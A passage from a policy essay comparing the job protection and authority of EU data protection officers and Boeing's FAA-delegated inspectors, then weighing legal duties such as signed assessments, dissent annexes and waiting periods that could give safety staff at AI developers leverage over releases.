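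The written reasons resemble the responses US agencies once had to give to responsible opposing views, but a company does not have to publish its assessment. Managers can also avoid involving the regulator by concluding that their safeguards are good enough. The officer may disagree but cannot overrule them.

Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, requires the company to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data, and to provide the necessary resources and access. The company may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management.

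Data protection officers have a duty of secrecy, so they generally can't take a disagreement to the press. They can take it to the regulator, because Article 39 makes them its contact point inside the company. A company that breaks any of these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But the officer "monitors and advises", according to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, and has no power to give orders.

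The duty to write an assessment has already helped to delay an AI product. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not seen an impact assessment. Google launched Bard in the EU about a month later, after further talks with the regulator. It is not known whether Google's own data protection staff wanted the delay, but they could now tell colleagues that a missing assessment might hold up a launch.

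### Two dismissals before the Court of Justice

Leistritz, a German company, made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018. That July it gave her notice, saying it was reorganising and would outsource both jobs. German law allowed a company to dismiss its data protection officer only for just cause, meaning facts so serious that the employer could not reasonably be expected to keep the person on through the notice period. The German courts that heard her case held that a reorganisation was not just cause.

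The company Leistritz argued that German law gave data protection officers more protection than the GDPR allowed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled against it in *Leistritz* (2022). The GDPR itself only forbids a company to dismiss or disadvantage officers because of how they do the job. It protects what the court called their "functional independence" and does not govern the rest of their employment. Member states may add stronger protection, as long as a company can still remove an officer who is unqualified or doesn't do the job properly.

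The difference matters most when a company gives an innocent reason for a dismissal, such as a reorganisation. Under the GDPR alone, a court has to decide whether that reason was genuine or a pretext for removing a critic. Under the German rule, the officer doesn't have to show why the company acted, because the company needs a serious reason whatever its motive. It must also dismiss the officer within two weeks of learning the facts it relies on. The protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the role, so a company can't avoid it by replacing the officer and dismissing them the next day. If a similar rule had covered Tomek Korbak, OpenAI would have needed to prove serious misconduct, whether or not he could show that he had made a protected report.

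Protection varies within the EU. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes a Brussels case in which an officer said his employer had dismissed him because of his role, while the employer cited professional shortcomings. He sought three months' salary for the loss of his protected status. A large company could easily afford to pay that sum to remove a persistent critic.

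The other case concerned an employee of the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden who chaired its works council, the body that represents staff. From 2015 he was also the data protection officer for X-FAB and several related companies (SCL, *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR*, 2023). X-FAB removed him as officer in December 2017 at the request of the regional data protection regulator, which thought the two roles incompatible.

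In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the CJEU again accepted Germany's just-cause rule. It also ruled that officers may have other duties, but that they have a conflict of interest if those duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data, because they would then be checking their own decisions. The court left national judges to apply this test to each case, and in June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court upheld the officer's removal.

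Regulators have fined companies whose data protection officers had conflicts of interest. In 2022 Berlin's regulator fined a subsidiary of an online retail group €525,000 because its officer also managed two companies that processed its customers' data. The regulator had warned the subsidiary a year earlier. Such enforcement protects the public from an officer who is too close to management, even if the officer has no complaint.

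### The regulators' 2023 inquiry

In 2023, twenty-five data protection authorities examined whether data protection officers had the position and resources that the GDPR requires. They received more than 17,000 replies, mostly to questionnaires. The European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) compiles the results. The board consists of the national regulators and the EU's own data protection supervisor.

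Most officers who replied said that they had the skills and resources they needed, that nobody told them how to do the job, and that their organisations generally consulted them and followed their advice. But regulators found organisations that had failed to appoint an officer, or had given the officer too little time or money, or conflicting duties. Some officers did not report directly to top management.

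These results are probably too favourable. The questions came from authorities that can fine an organisation for a breach it admits, and companies that neglect their officers may have been less likely to respond. Managers may also follow an officer's advice because the officer has learned to give only advice they will accept. The inquiry didn't compare what officers had recommended with what their companies then did, which would be a better measure of influence.

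In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including EU-wide lists of activities that do or don't need an impact assessment and a common template for writing one. The lists could save data protection officers from arguing over whether the company needs an assessment, but officers could no longer object to an exempt activity on the grounds that it needs one. The Commission proposed no change to the articles on officers' independence.

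### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

US aviation regulators have delegated some of their work to people outside government since the 1920s, partly because they could never hire enough specialists to check every component. Under a 2005 rule, the FAA can grant a company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it run a unit of employees who act for the agency. Boeing received its first ODA in 2009.

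Members of Boeing's unit approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. Boeing pays them, but when they perform these tasks they represent the FAA and must act independently of the company. For example, a structural engineer might have to decide whether a test shows that a wing her colleagues designed meets federal standards.

A unit member can refuse to approve something that does not meet the standard. Boeing may then have to redesign the part, run another test, or persuade the FAA that its interpretation is right. A data protection officer can only advise against a plan, and managers may go ahead once they have considered the advice.

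### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In the original design, a faulty reading from a single sensor could activate it repeatedly. This contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee published the results of its investigation. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. The committee found several instances in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had failed to alert the agency to possible safety or certification problems.

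The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees. Of the respondents, 39 percent had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered their work in general, so it doesn't show that fear kept anyone quiet about this software. Some of these employees may have accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within a few seconds. Legal independence would not have corrected that mistake, although an FAA engineer with the same test result might have questioned it.

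According to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020), the FAA alleged in August 2020 that Boeing managers had harassed unit members to make them inspect aircraft faster, threatened to replace them, and pressed them to inspect an aircraft that was not ready. After one manager in the unit reported undue pressure, Boeing declined to interview that manager for a promotion, even though the FAA considered the manager highly qualified.

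Shortly before the crashes, Congress moved to expand delegation. An act of October 5, 2018, required the FAA to delegate fully the functions listed in a company's approved manual unless the agency found a safety or public interest reason for a limit. The first 737 MAX crash came 24 days later. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, so the new rule could not have caused the crash.

### What Congress changed in 2020

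Congress removed that instruction in December 2020, when it passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. The reformed delegation rules, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, give unit members more contact with the FAA:

- The FAA must approve each new unit member who works for an aircraft designer. It can withdraw its approval at any time, and the member can appeal within the agency but not in court.
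- The FAA must assign its own specialists to advise the unit members who judge whether a large aircraft complies with the rules, and to monitor their work.
- Neither the FAA nor the company may stop unit members from talking to the agency's staff or asking for their advice.

A statute guarantees Boeing unit members contact with the FAA, so a Boeing manager could not lawfully treat a conversation with the agency as a breach of procedure. A similar rule would have helped Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

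The act also bans interference with a unit member's work, and a Boeing supervisor who breaks the ban can face a personal fine. But the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) defines interference narrowly. It covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, if a reasonable person would conclude that the supervisor intended to influence the member improperly, and other work that conflicts with the member's official duties. A disappointing pay rise would probably not count unless someone had explicitly threatened the member with it.

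Members must report interference to a Boeing office, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA, so the company writes the first account of any misconduct. A member who distrusts that process can still call the FAA directly. The 2020 act also extended an aviation whistleblower law to aircraft manufacturers, so an employee whom Boeing punishes for reporting a safety violation can complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement.

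### Pressure after the reform

Complaints continued after the new rules. In 2021 the FAA questioned a small sample of Boeing's unit members, and about 35 percent raised concerns, including difficulty being open with the agency. That year the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*.

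The fullest evidence is in the FAA's 2024 *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, written by a panel that Congress had required. Over a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA.

It found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation by moving management of the unit away from the engineers who design the aircraft. But Boeing still ranked unit members for pay and layoffs, and some said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Others had barely met their new supervisors and in practice still answered to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her salary and career, also took part in the annual audit of her work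 for the FAA.

Boeing had an anonymous reporting system called Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to raise concerns with their own managers. The panel could not verify that Boeing recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Managers might also have to investigate reports from within their own chain of command. In 2022 product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses.

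The panel also learned that FAA managers had at times agreed with Boeing to overrule both a unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. This may be the most discouraging finding for an internal safety advocate, because unit members get their authority from the FAA, and their refusal means little if its senior officials will settle the matter directly with the company.

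The interviews do not show how common retaliation was. The panel relied mainly on qualitative evidence, and confidentiality agreements kept proprietary details out of its report. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

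About seven weeks before the report came out, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Michigan Public (2025) reported that federal investigators later blamed failures in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight and ineffective inspections by the FAA. The FAA (2025) then proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one violation, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already found that the aircraft didn't comply with the standards.

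The case suggests that the unit member was willing to make an unwelcome finding, and that the FAA could learn about the pressure. The fines were the largest the law allowed, but Boeing took in as much every 21 minutes in 2023, when its revenue was about $78 billion. Delaying an aircraft for a few weeks could easily cost more than the fines.

### Boeing's powers restored in 2026

The FAA took over the final safety checks on every new 737 MAX in 2019 and every new 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing's unit and government inspectors did these checks in alternate weeks. They reached similar results, and in July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could certify all the aircraft itself again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The agency said its inspectors would have more time to look for defects earlier in production.

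The FAA's comparison was a sensible way to test whether company employees applied the same standards as outsiders. But Boeing's unit knew about it, so managers had a strong reason not to interfere while it was under way. The comparison also covered final checks on finished aircraft, whereas the worst failure with the 737 MAX was in the approval of its design.

In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general began an audit of how well the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that Boeing is struggling to raise 737 MAX production from 42 to 47 aircraft a month and plans to cut about 2,500 jobs. Unit members may find it harder to refuse to sign during layoffs, especially if the company still ranks them alongside other employees.

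### Protection without power, and power without protection

Data protection officers are better protected under European law than Boeing's unit members are, but the company still makes the decision. The unit members exercise some of the government's authority, although their pay and careers still depend on Boeing.

| | Data protection officer | Boeing unit member |
|---|---|---|
| **Job protection** | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job; Germany also requires just cause | Ban on blatant interference, plus a whistleblower law; Boeing controls pay and layoffs |
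| **Visibility of the record** | The regulator can demand the assessment; the public usually can't see it | The FAA can inspect records and talk to members; the public sees little |
| **Source of authority** | The GDPR gives a right to be consulted | The FAA delegates power to approve or refuse |
| **Time** | Before the activity starts, plus up to 14 weeks if the company must consult the regulator | Throughout certification, which can take years, but with pressure to meet delivery dates |
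| **Who outside can enforce** | Data protection regulators, and courts | The FAA, and the Labor Department in retaliation cases |

The two weaknesses are related. Managers can ignore an officer's advice with few immediate consequences, so they may have no need to threaten the officer. But they need a unit member's approval to deliver an aircraft, which gives them a reason to apply pressure. The more power a law gives an internal safety advocate, the more job protection the advocate is likely to need.

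Protection alone may also lead a company to leave the officer out of discussions, a risk that economists in federal agencies also described. The GDPR tries to prevent this by requiring companies to consult the officer early, but it is easier to prove that a company dismissed an officer than that it told her about a project too late.

### What each design would mean at an AI developer

OpenAI has a data protection officer for its European users. That officer can advise against training a model on people's private messages, but has no special role in assessing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A law modelled on the GDPR could create a similar post, a safety officer for catastrophic risk. The developer would have to ask the safety officer for written advice before a release, record its reasons if it rejected the advice, and consult a regulator if a high risk remained.

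The regulator's eight weeks would be a serious delay. OpenAI's main models from August 2025 to March 2026 came out an average of 70 days apart, and a full 14-week consultation would last 98 days. Managers would therefore have good reason to reduce a risk until they no longer had to consult anyone, but equally good reason to understate it. The law would need to let the officer, as well as managers, refer a case to the regulator.

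The *X-FAB* rule would also force developers to separate some jobs. Their safety researchers often design the safeguards that they later assess, as OpenAI's Preparedness team did, but an officer could not do both under a rule like the GDPR's. This separation would make the assessment more credible, but the officer could lack some of the technical knowledge that comes from building the system.

Under a law modelled on aviation law, a government agency would approve certain evaluators at each developer, and the company could not release a model until one of them had certified it. These evaluators would have a right to call the agency without asking a manager. Embedded evaluators are employed by someone other than the developer, which protects their pay, but their current agreements only allow them to publish criticism or report it to the company's board.

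This design would be much harder to copy. A Boeing engineer can compare a wing with detailed federal standards developed over decades. There is no agreed standard for how much help with a pathogen is too much, or for how reliable a model's safeguards must be, so an AI evaluator's signature might express little more than a personal opinion. The FAA also has its own engineers and test pilots who can question a company's findings. An agency without comparable staff would have to trust the people it was supposed to supervise.

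Aircraft also change more slowly than AI models, which a developer may update every few weeks. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX, and a certified design stays much the same until the manufacturer applies to change it. A delegated evaluator at an AI developer would also need authority over dangerous tests and internal use, since the Hugging Face breach happened before any release.

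Boeing's comparison with government inspectors would be easier to repeat with AI. Staff and outside evaluators could test exactly the same model without seeing each other's results, and an agency could investigate any large difference. Testing software twice is also cheaper than inspecting an aircraft twice.

Neither law deals with equity on the scale common at AI developers. The GDPR's ban on penalties might stop a company from denying its data protection officer new shares because she gave critical advice, but it would not cover a fall in the value of shares she already owned if she delayed a product. The expert panel worried about Boeing engineers' salaries and places in the layoff rankings. An AI evaluator with a similar power to refuse could own several million dollars of shares whose value depends on whether she signs.

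## Assessment duties that would give AI safety staff outside leverage

SB 53 does not require a company to warn the state of a specific catastrophic danger if nobody has broken a law. LawAI points out that this leaves that responsibility to employees. Seven additional duties would put more of the burden on the company. Some come from published proposals for AI, and others have precedents in the rules on auditors, mergers and chemicals. The table shows which of the five conditions each duty would mainly supply.

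| Duty | Conditions supplied | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed assessment, filed before release | Authority, visibility to the regulator | The signatory and the regulator |
| Dissent annex with a written answer | Visibility | Overruled staff, the board and the regulator |
| Delayed publication with reviewed redactions | Visibility to the public | Journalists, researchers and insurers |
| Protected safety officer | Job protection, authority | The officer, and colleagues with concerns |
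| Report when a signatory is dismissed or reassigned | Job protection, visibility | The regulator and the former signatory |
| Short wait after an unresolved dissent | Time | The dissenter and the regulator |
| Petition or private right of action | Outside enforcement | Watchdog groups and residents |

### A signed assessment, filed before release

SB 53 lets a developer publish its risk summary on the day of release, and nobody has to sign it. Under a stronger duty, a named safety lead would sign the full assessment, and the company would send it to a regulator at least a week before release. A lead who thought the assessment misleading could refuse to sign. Managers would then have to fix the problem or find someone else to sign, and the regulator could ask why the signer had changed.

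The closest bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require each of the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside body that the government licenses to judge a company's safety measures. The organisation would write an assessment at least every six months, and a senior person there would certify that it was accurate and omitted nothing material. The regulator and the company would receive the assessment at the same time, so the company's managers could not edit it first. But OpenAI's main models recently came out an average of 70 days apart, so two or three could appear between assessments.

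A filing before release may also come too late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, so the duty would have to cover internal use and risky tests too.

A company could comply by choosing an agreeable signatory and filing a long, vague document. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst expected similar behaviour with algorithmic impact assessments, which study the harm an automated system might do. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he argued that laws requiring these assessments inevitably leave companies some discretion, because only they have the necessary information, and that companies will tend to use that discretion to avoid liability and protect profits. He still thought the assessments worthwhile, since policymakers could learn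 from the documents even if companies complied imperfectly.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows why it matters who decides whether an assessment duty applies. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use certain tools of this kind to publish bias audits of them. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether their tools were covered, so the researchers could not tell who was breaking the law. A duty on AI developers would be harder to avoid if it required a filing for every model above a set threshold, even a model the company considered harmless.

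Outside audits are the usual answer to box-ticking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditors who can interview staff and read records of how a company made its safety decisions. Such an auditor could discover that the signatory had never seen the main test results. But the paper warns that auditing could itself become a checkbox exercise. One reason is that a company may want a favourable audit more than a searching one. Connecticut's pilot programme lets companies use verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). That paper also warns that many evaluators and developers' employees know one another and think alike about risk.

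### A dissent annex that the company must answer

The nearest published proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is a voluntary standard for reports on new models. Under it, developers would disclose any notable disagreement about chemical and biological risks, explain how they dealt with it, and state how long safety teams had to consider the results. In an invented example, three of eight team members object to a model's risk rating. An outside panel supports the majority by two to one, and the company keeps the rating but agrees to re-evaluate the model sooner.

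Under this standard, the company decides whether a disagreement was notable. A legal duty could instead let the overruled employee write the annex and file it without a manager's permission. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar process between companies and outside verifiers, in which the company documents its response and unresolved disputes stay in the record. The legal duty would give AI staff roughly what the old opposing-views rule gave agency biologists.

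A company could answer every dissent with a standard paragraph from its lawyers. It could also prevent written dissent by leaving a sceptic off the team or settling the question over the phone. As a partial remedy, McCaslin and colleagues want companies to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they recorded this before the tests. A company that had told a regulator which score would worry it could not easily change its mind after a model reached that score.

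Internal auditors could look for decisions that were never recorded. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a team that reports to the board and could examine how managers approve releases and override objections. They expect such audits to cost less and disrupt releases less than auditing the models themselves. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) also supports internal audit but warns that senior managers can capture it.

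An evaluator who fears being blamed for a disaster might also attach a dissent to every assessment, and the regulator would soon stop reading the dissents. A page limit could help, as could requiring each dissent to identify its evidence and the change that would resolve it. The FDA's experience suggests that the problem is manageable. Its reviewers recorded disagreements in about a quarter of the drug approvals that MacGregor and colleagues studied, often enough to be useful but not so often that readers would ignore them.

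### Delayed publication with reviewed redactions

A regulator could read the assessment and annex immediately, while the public would receive them later, with dangerous details and trade secrets removed. The U.S. House of Representatives bill contains parts of this design. A developer that redacted a published report would have to describe and justify the redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years, and send the regulator an unredacted copy. If the developer first supplied a model confidentially for security reasons, it could postpone publishing the report, but the regulator would still receive it on time.

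Kalkar and colleagues would give the full findings of an assessment to the company and its oversight body, anonymised lessons to standards bodies, and a short statement of the result and its limits to everyone. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body read any information too dangerous to publish and vouch for the company's account.

Publication might come 90 days after release. By then, some commercial secrets would have lost much of their value, but instructions for making a pathogen would be just as dangerous, so a fixed date could not apply to everything. Thieves would also target the regulator's files. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company and keeping only its conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let developers require compliance auditors to work on the developers' premises and restrict what the auditors copy.

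Companies could comply while redacting every embarrassing sentence as a trade secret, so the regulator would need the power to reject redactions and enough staff to use it. Even a heavily redacted annex could record that the safety lead had opposed the release.

### A protected safety officer

A safety officer for catastrophic risk could have the same job protection and right to be consulted as German data protection officers, and the same right to call the regulator directly as Boeing unit members.

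A company could most easily defeat this duty by appointing someone who will not object. It could also give an independent-minded officer too few staff, or invite her to meetings only after executives had decided. A regulator could check her budget and the date she first saw each model's test results, but would find it harder to measure her willingness to object.

The officer would also need legal protection for the colleagues who brought her bad news. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 to add nearly the same protections as those in Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the annual defence bill. That would help engineers outside the safety team. Without such a law, they might not tell the officer about problems they knew of, even if she were well protected herself.

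### A report when a signatory is dismissed or reassigned

US securities rules provide a precedent. A public company that dismisses its outside auditor must tell the SEC within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement over its accounts. It must also ask the auditor to state in a letter whether the company's explanation is correct, and must file that letter.

A rule could require an AI developer to tell the regulator within days when it dismisses or reassigns someone who signed an assessment, and require the former signatory to send a separate account. If this rule had covered the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, a regulator would have had both explanations while it could still ask for messages and access records. Managers might also be more careful about removing a critic if they had to give a reason that the critic could dispute.

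The company might blame the dismissal on a reorganisation, or delay it until after the release. It might leave the signatory in the job but remove her access to new models, or pay her to resign. The duty would therefore have to cover resignations and loss of access, and last for perhaps a year after each signature. These reports would need to be confidential at first, because some dismissals involve accusations that are unrelated to safety and may be false.

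### A short wait after an unresolved dissent

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. Officials can end the wait early if they have no concerns. A similar but shorter wait could apply to AI developers, but only when a signatory's dissent remains unresolved.

This duty would give managers the strongest reason to negotiate, since they could avoid a delay by dealing with the objection. It would also be the easiest to abuse, because a stubborn evaluator could hold up every release. The regulator would therefore need to be able to dismiss a weak dissent within a day or two.

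A company could wait out the delay and release the same model. A regulator could act only if its other powers allowed it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 does not prohibit deployment. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days, or for 90 days after a formal finding. The power would not cover a serious danger that was not yet imminent, and the bill makes the verifier, rather than the company's own staff, responsible for referring a model to the Secretary.

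Delay may also favour less careful rivals. A single 14-day wait probably wouldn't change which company leads, but five would last as long as OpenAI's recent average gap between major models. Foreign developers might avoid the rule altogether. The rule could also reward intimidation, because a company whose staff felt free to dissent would face more waits than one whose staff were afraid. Letting outside verifiers trigger a wait as well would reduce that advantage.

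### A petition or private right of action

Outsiders could ask the regulator to investigate a missing assessment or an inadequate answer, and the regulator would have to reply by a deadline. One model is the Toxic Substances Control Act, parts of which let anyone petition the EPA to regulate a chemical and sue if the agency refuses or does not answer within 90 days. But a lawsuit can take far longer than a release cycle. Several groups petitioned the EPA about fluoride in drinking water in 2016, and a federal judge did not order the agency to act until September 2024.

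People given a direct right to sue an AI developer in federal court would still need standing, because Congress cannot waive the requirement of a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for those alerts. Someone who fears what an unreleased model might do would usually have an even less concrete injury. Environmental plaintiffs can often point to a river they use, but the possible victims of a pathogen could live anywhere.

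A duty to publish might make it easier for outside groups to sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that they said a campaign finance law required an organisation to disclose. A group that needed a missing dissent annex for its work might make a similar argument, although later cases have been stricter. It could not make that argument if the law made the annex permanently confidential.

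California's courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, so the state legislature could let residents sue in state court. The state already relies largely on private lawsuits to enforce its environmental review law. Plaintiffs could force a company to produce a missing annex, but if the law required only paperwork, the company could complete the annex and release the same model. Competitors might also sue to delay one another. The FRONTIER Act leaves enforcement of its reporting duties to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who opt in.

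### One release over 30 days

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco plans to release a model on day 14. The numbers and deadlines in this example are illustrative. On day 1 a safety lead and her team of eight receive the finished version. By day 5 they have run a trial in which 40 people with no laboratory training attempt a harmless substitute for one step in making a pathogen. Twelve of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with 4 of the 20 who have only the internet.

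The safety lead asks for three weeks to strengthen the model's filters. On day 6 an executive overrules her, saying that the trial was small and that the company's framework does not define how much help is too much.

Under the combined design, the company must file a signed assessment seven days before release and answer any dissent within three days. If the dissent remains unresolved, the company must wait another 14 days. If the company reassigns a signatory, it must report the change within two days.

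| Day | Current California law | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The company has nothing to file. | The company files the assessment. The safety lead signs it and attaches a two-page dissent. |
| 8 | She writes to the attorney general. | Two specialists at the regulator read both documents. |
| 10 | The company prepares for the launch. | The company answers that the trial was too small. The 14-day wait begins. |
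| 14 | The company releases the model. Its report gives the trial results accurately and calls the risk acceptable. | The company cannot release the model yet. |
| 16 | A manager moves her to another project. | A manager moves her to another project. |
| 18 | She looks for a lawyer. | The company reports the move, and she sends her own account. The regulator interviews her and asks an outside evaluator to check the filters. |
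| 22 | The model is on sale with its original filters. | The company has strengthened the filters. In a repeat trial, 5 of 20 people succeed with the model. |
| 24 | She prepares a retaliation claim. | The wait ends, and the company releases the improved model. |
| 30 | The public does not know that she objected. | A public summary states that the safety lead dissented and that the company then improved the filters. |

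Under current law, SB 53 probably protects her letter, but the attorney general has no clear power to stop the release. If she also uses the company's internal channel, the first update to her and the report to directors may both arrive after day 14. LawAI also points out that employees report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, while companies send their incident reports and risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Each office may therefore see only one side of the dispute.

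The combined design does not guarantee the better outcome. The company could spend the wait preparing its advertising and release the original model on day 24. The regulator could block the release only if the law also set a safety standard or gave officials an emergency power. The evaluator might also agree with the executive that the trial was too small, in which case the public would have waited ten days without any benefit.

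The more important effect might come on day 6, before anyone files anything. An executive who knew that overruling the safety lead would delay the launch by ten days might offer to block most questions about pathogens until better filters were ready. The safety lead could accept and sign without a dissent. Taylor described this kind of bargaining, which would leave little trace in the regulator's files. Colleagues could also pressure her, since they would know her signature was holding up the launch.

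### Limits on compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak. Courts more readily uphold rules that require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product, but an opinion about the product's dangers may not qualify.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content, even though companies would have given the assessments to the attorney general on request rather than to the public. The judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions about harmful speech, and contrasted this with a rule that required factual figures about privacy requests. An AI developer could use the case to challenge a duty to write about dangerous model outputs. California could reply that testing whether a model helps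 people make weapons is closer to an ordinary product safety test. Courts have not settled the question.

The duties would be legally safer if they mainly required facts, such as the test results, the number of days staff had, and whether any signatory dissented. The state could also reduce the legal risk by having the employee file the annex and the regulator publish it. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make a utility put a critic's newsletter in its billing envelopes, and a company might similarly object to publishing an employee's dissent on its own website. The requirement that the company answer in writing could still be challenged, but requiring a short factual reply should be easier to defend than requiring the company to admit danger.

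### Federal preemption

Congress could block most of these state duties. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee after being introduced in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the earlier Great American AI Act draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

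The signed assessment, the annex and the publication duty would probably fall under the bill's ban. The safety officer's job protection might survive as part of a general employment law, because the bill preserves laws that apply to every industry. The bill itself has no section protecting staff. It would let the official in charge raise the computing threshold for coverage, but not lower it as training methods improve.

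The bill is stronger than SB 53 in some respects. It would set a standard by having verifiers judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. It would let attorneys general seek court orders as well as fines. Verifiers would already have access to a developer's staff and send their reports straight to the regulator, so Congress could, with a short amendment, require each report to include a dissent annex containing any written objection from the company's safety staff and the company's answer.

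Political resistance may be a greater obstacle than drafting. According to Stanford Law School, SB 53 reflects what California's political process would accept after rejecting stronger provisions, including a regulatory board. Mandatory waits and private lawsuits would probably meet the same opposition.

### Which designs hold up best

A signed assessment with a dissent annex, filed confidentially before release, seems the most robust design. It need not delay a release or depend on anyone's standing to sue, and a regulator could keep dangerous details secret. Experience at two agencies suggests that it could work. FDA reviewers continue to record disagreements that they expect the public to read, and the grazing specialists' deleted draft helped to defeat the Bureau of Land Management in court. Both cases show that a written objection can remain useful after managers have rejected it, though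 they don't show that a company would change a model in response.

Requiring a report when a signatory departs would be easy to add, and it would deter companies from silencing a dissenter in the simplest way, by removing them. A similar requirement in auditing shows that companies can comply, but it doesn't show that auditors become more willing to object. A protected officer would be more useful with these records than without them, because managers can ignore European officers' advice even when the officers' jobs are secure.

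The evidence for a waiting period is more mixed. Experience with environmental review suggests that an avoidable delay can give staff leverage, but also that agencies may respond by improving their paperwork. A wait of a week or two, which a regulator could end early, would test whether AI developers behave differently without delaying releases for long. Private lawsuits gave environmental analysts much of their influence, but they are the least reliable design for AI because plaintiffs may lack standing and courts may rule too late. A petition that the regulator had to answer within two weeks would be weaker than a lawsuit, but it could produce an answer before the next model came out.
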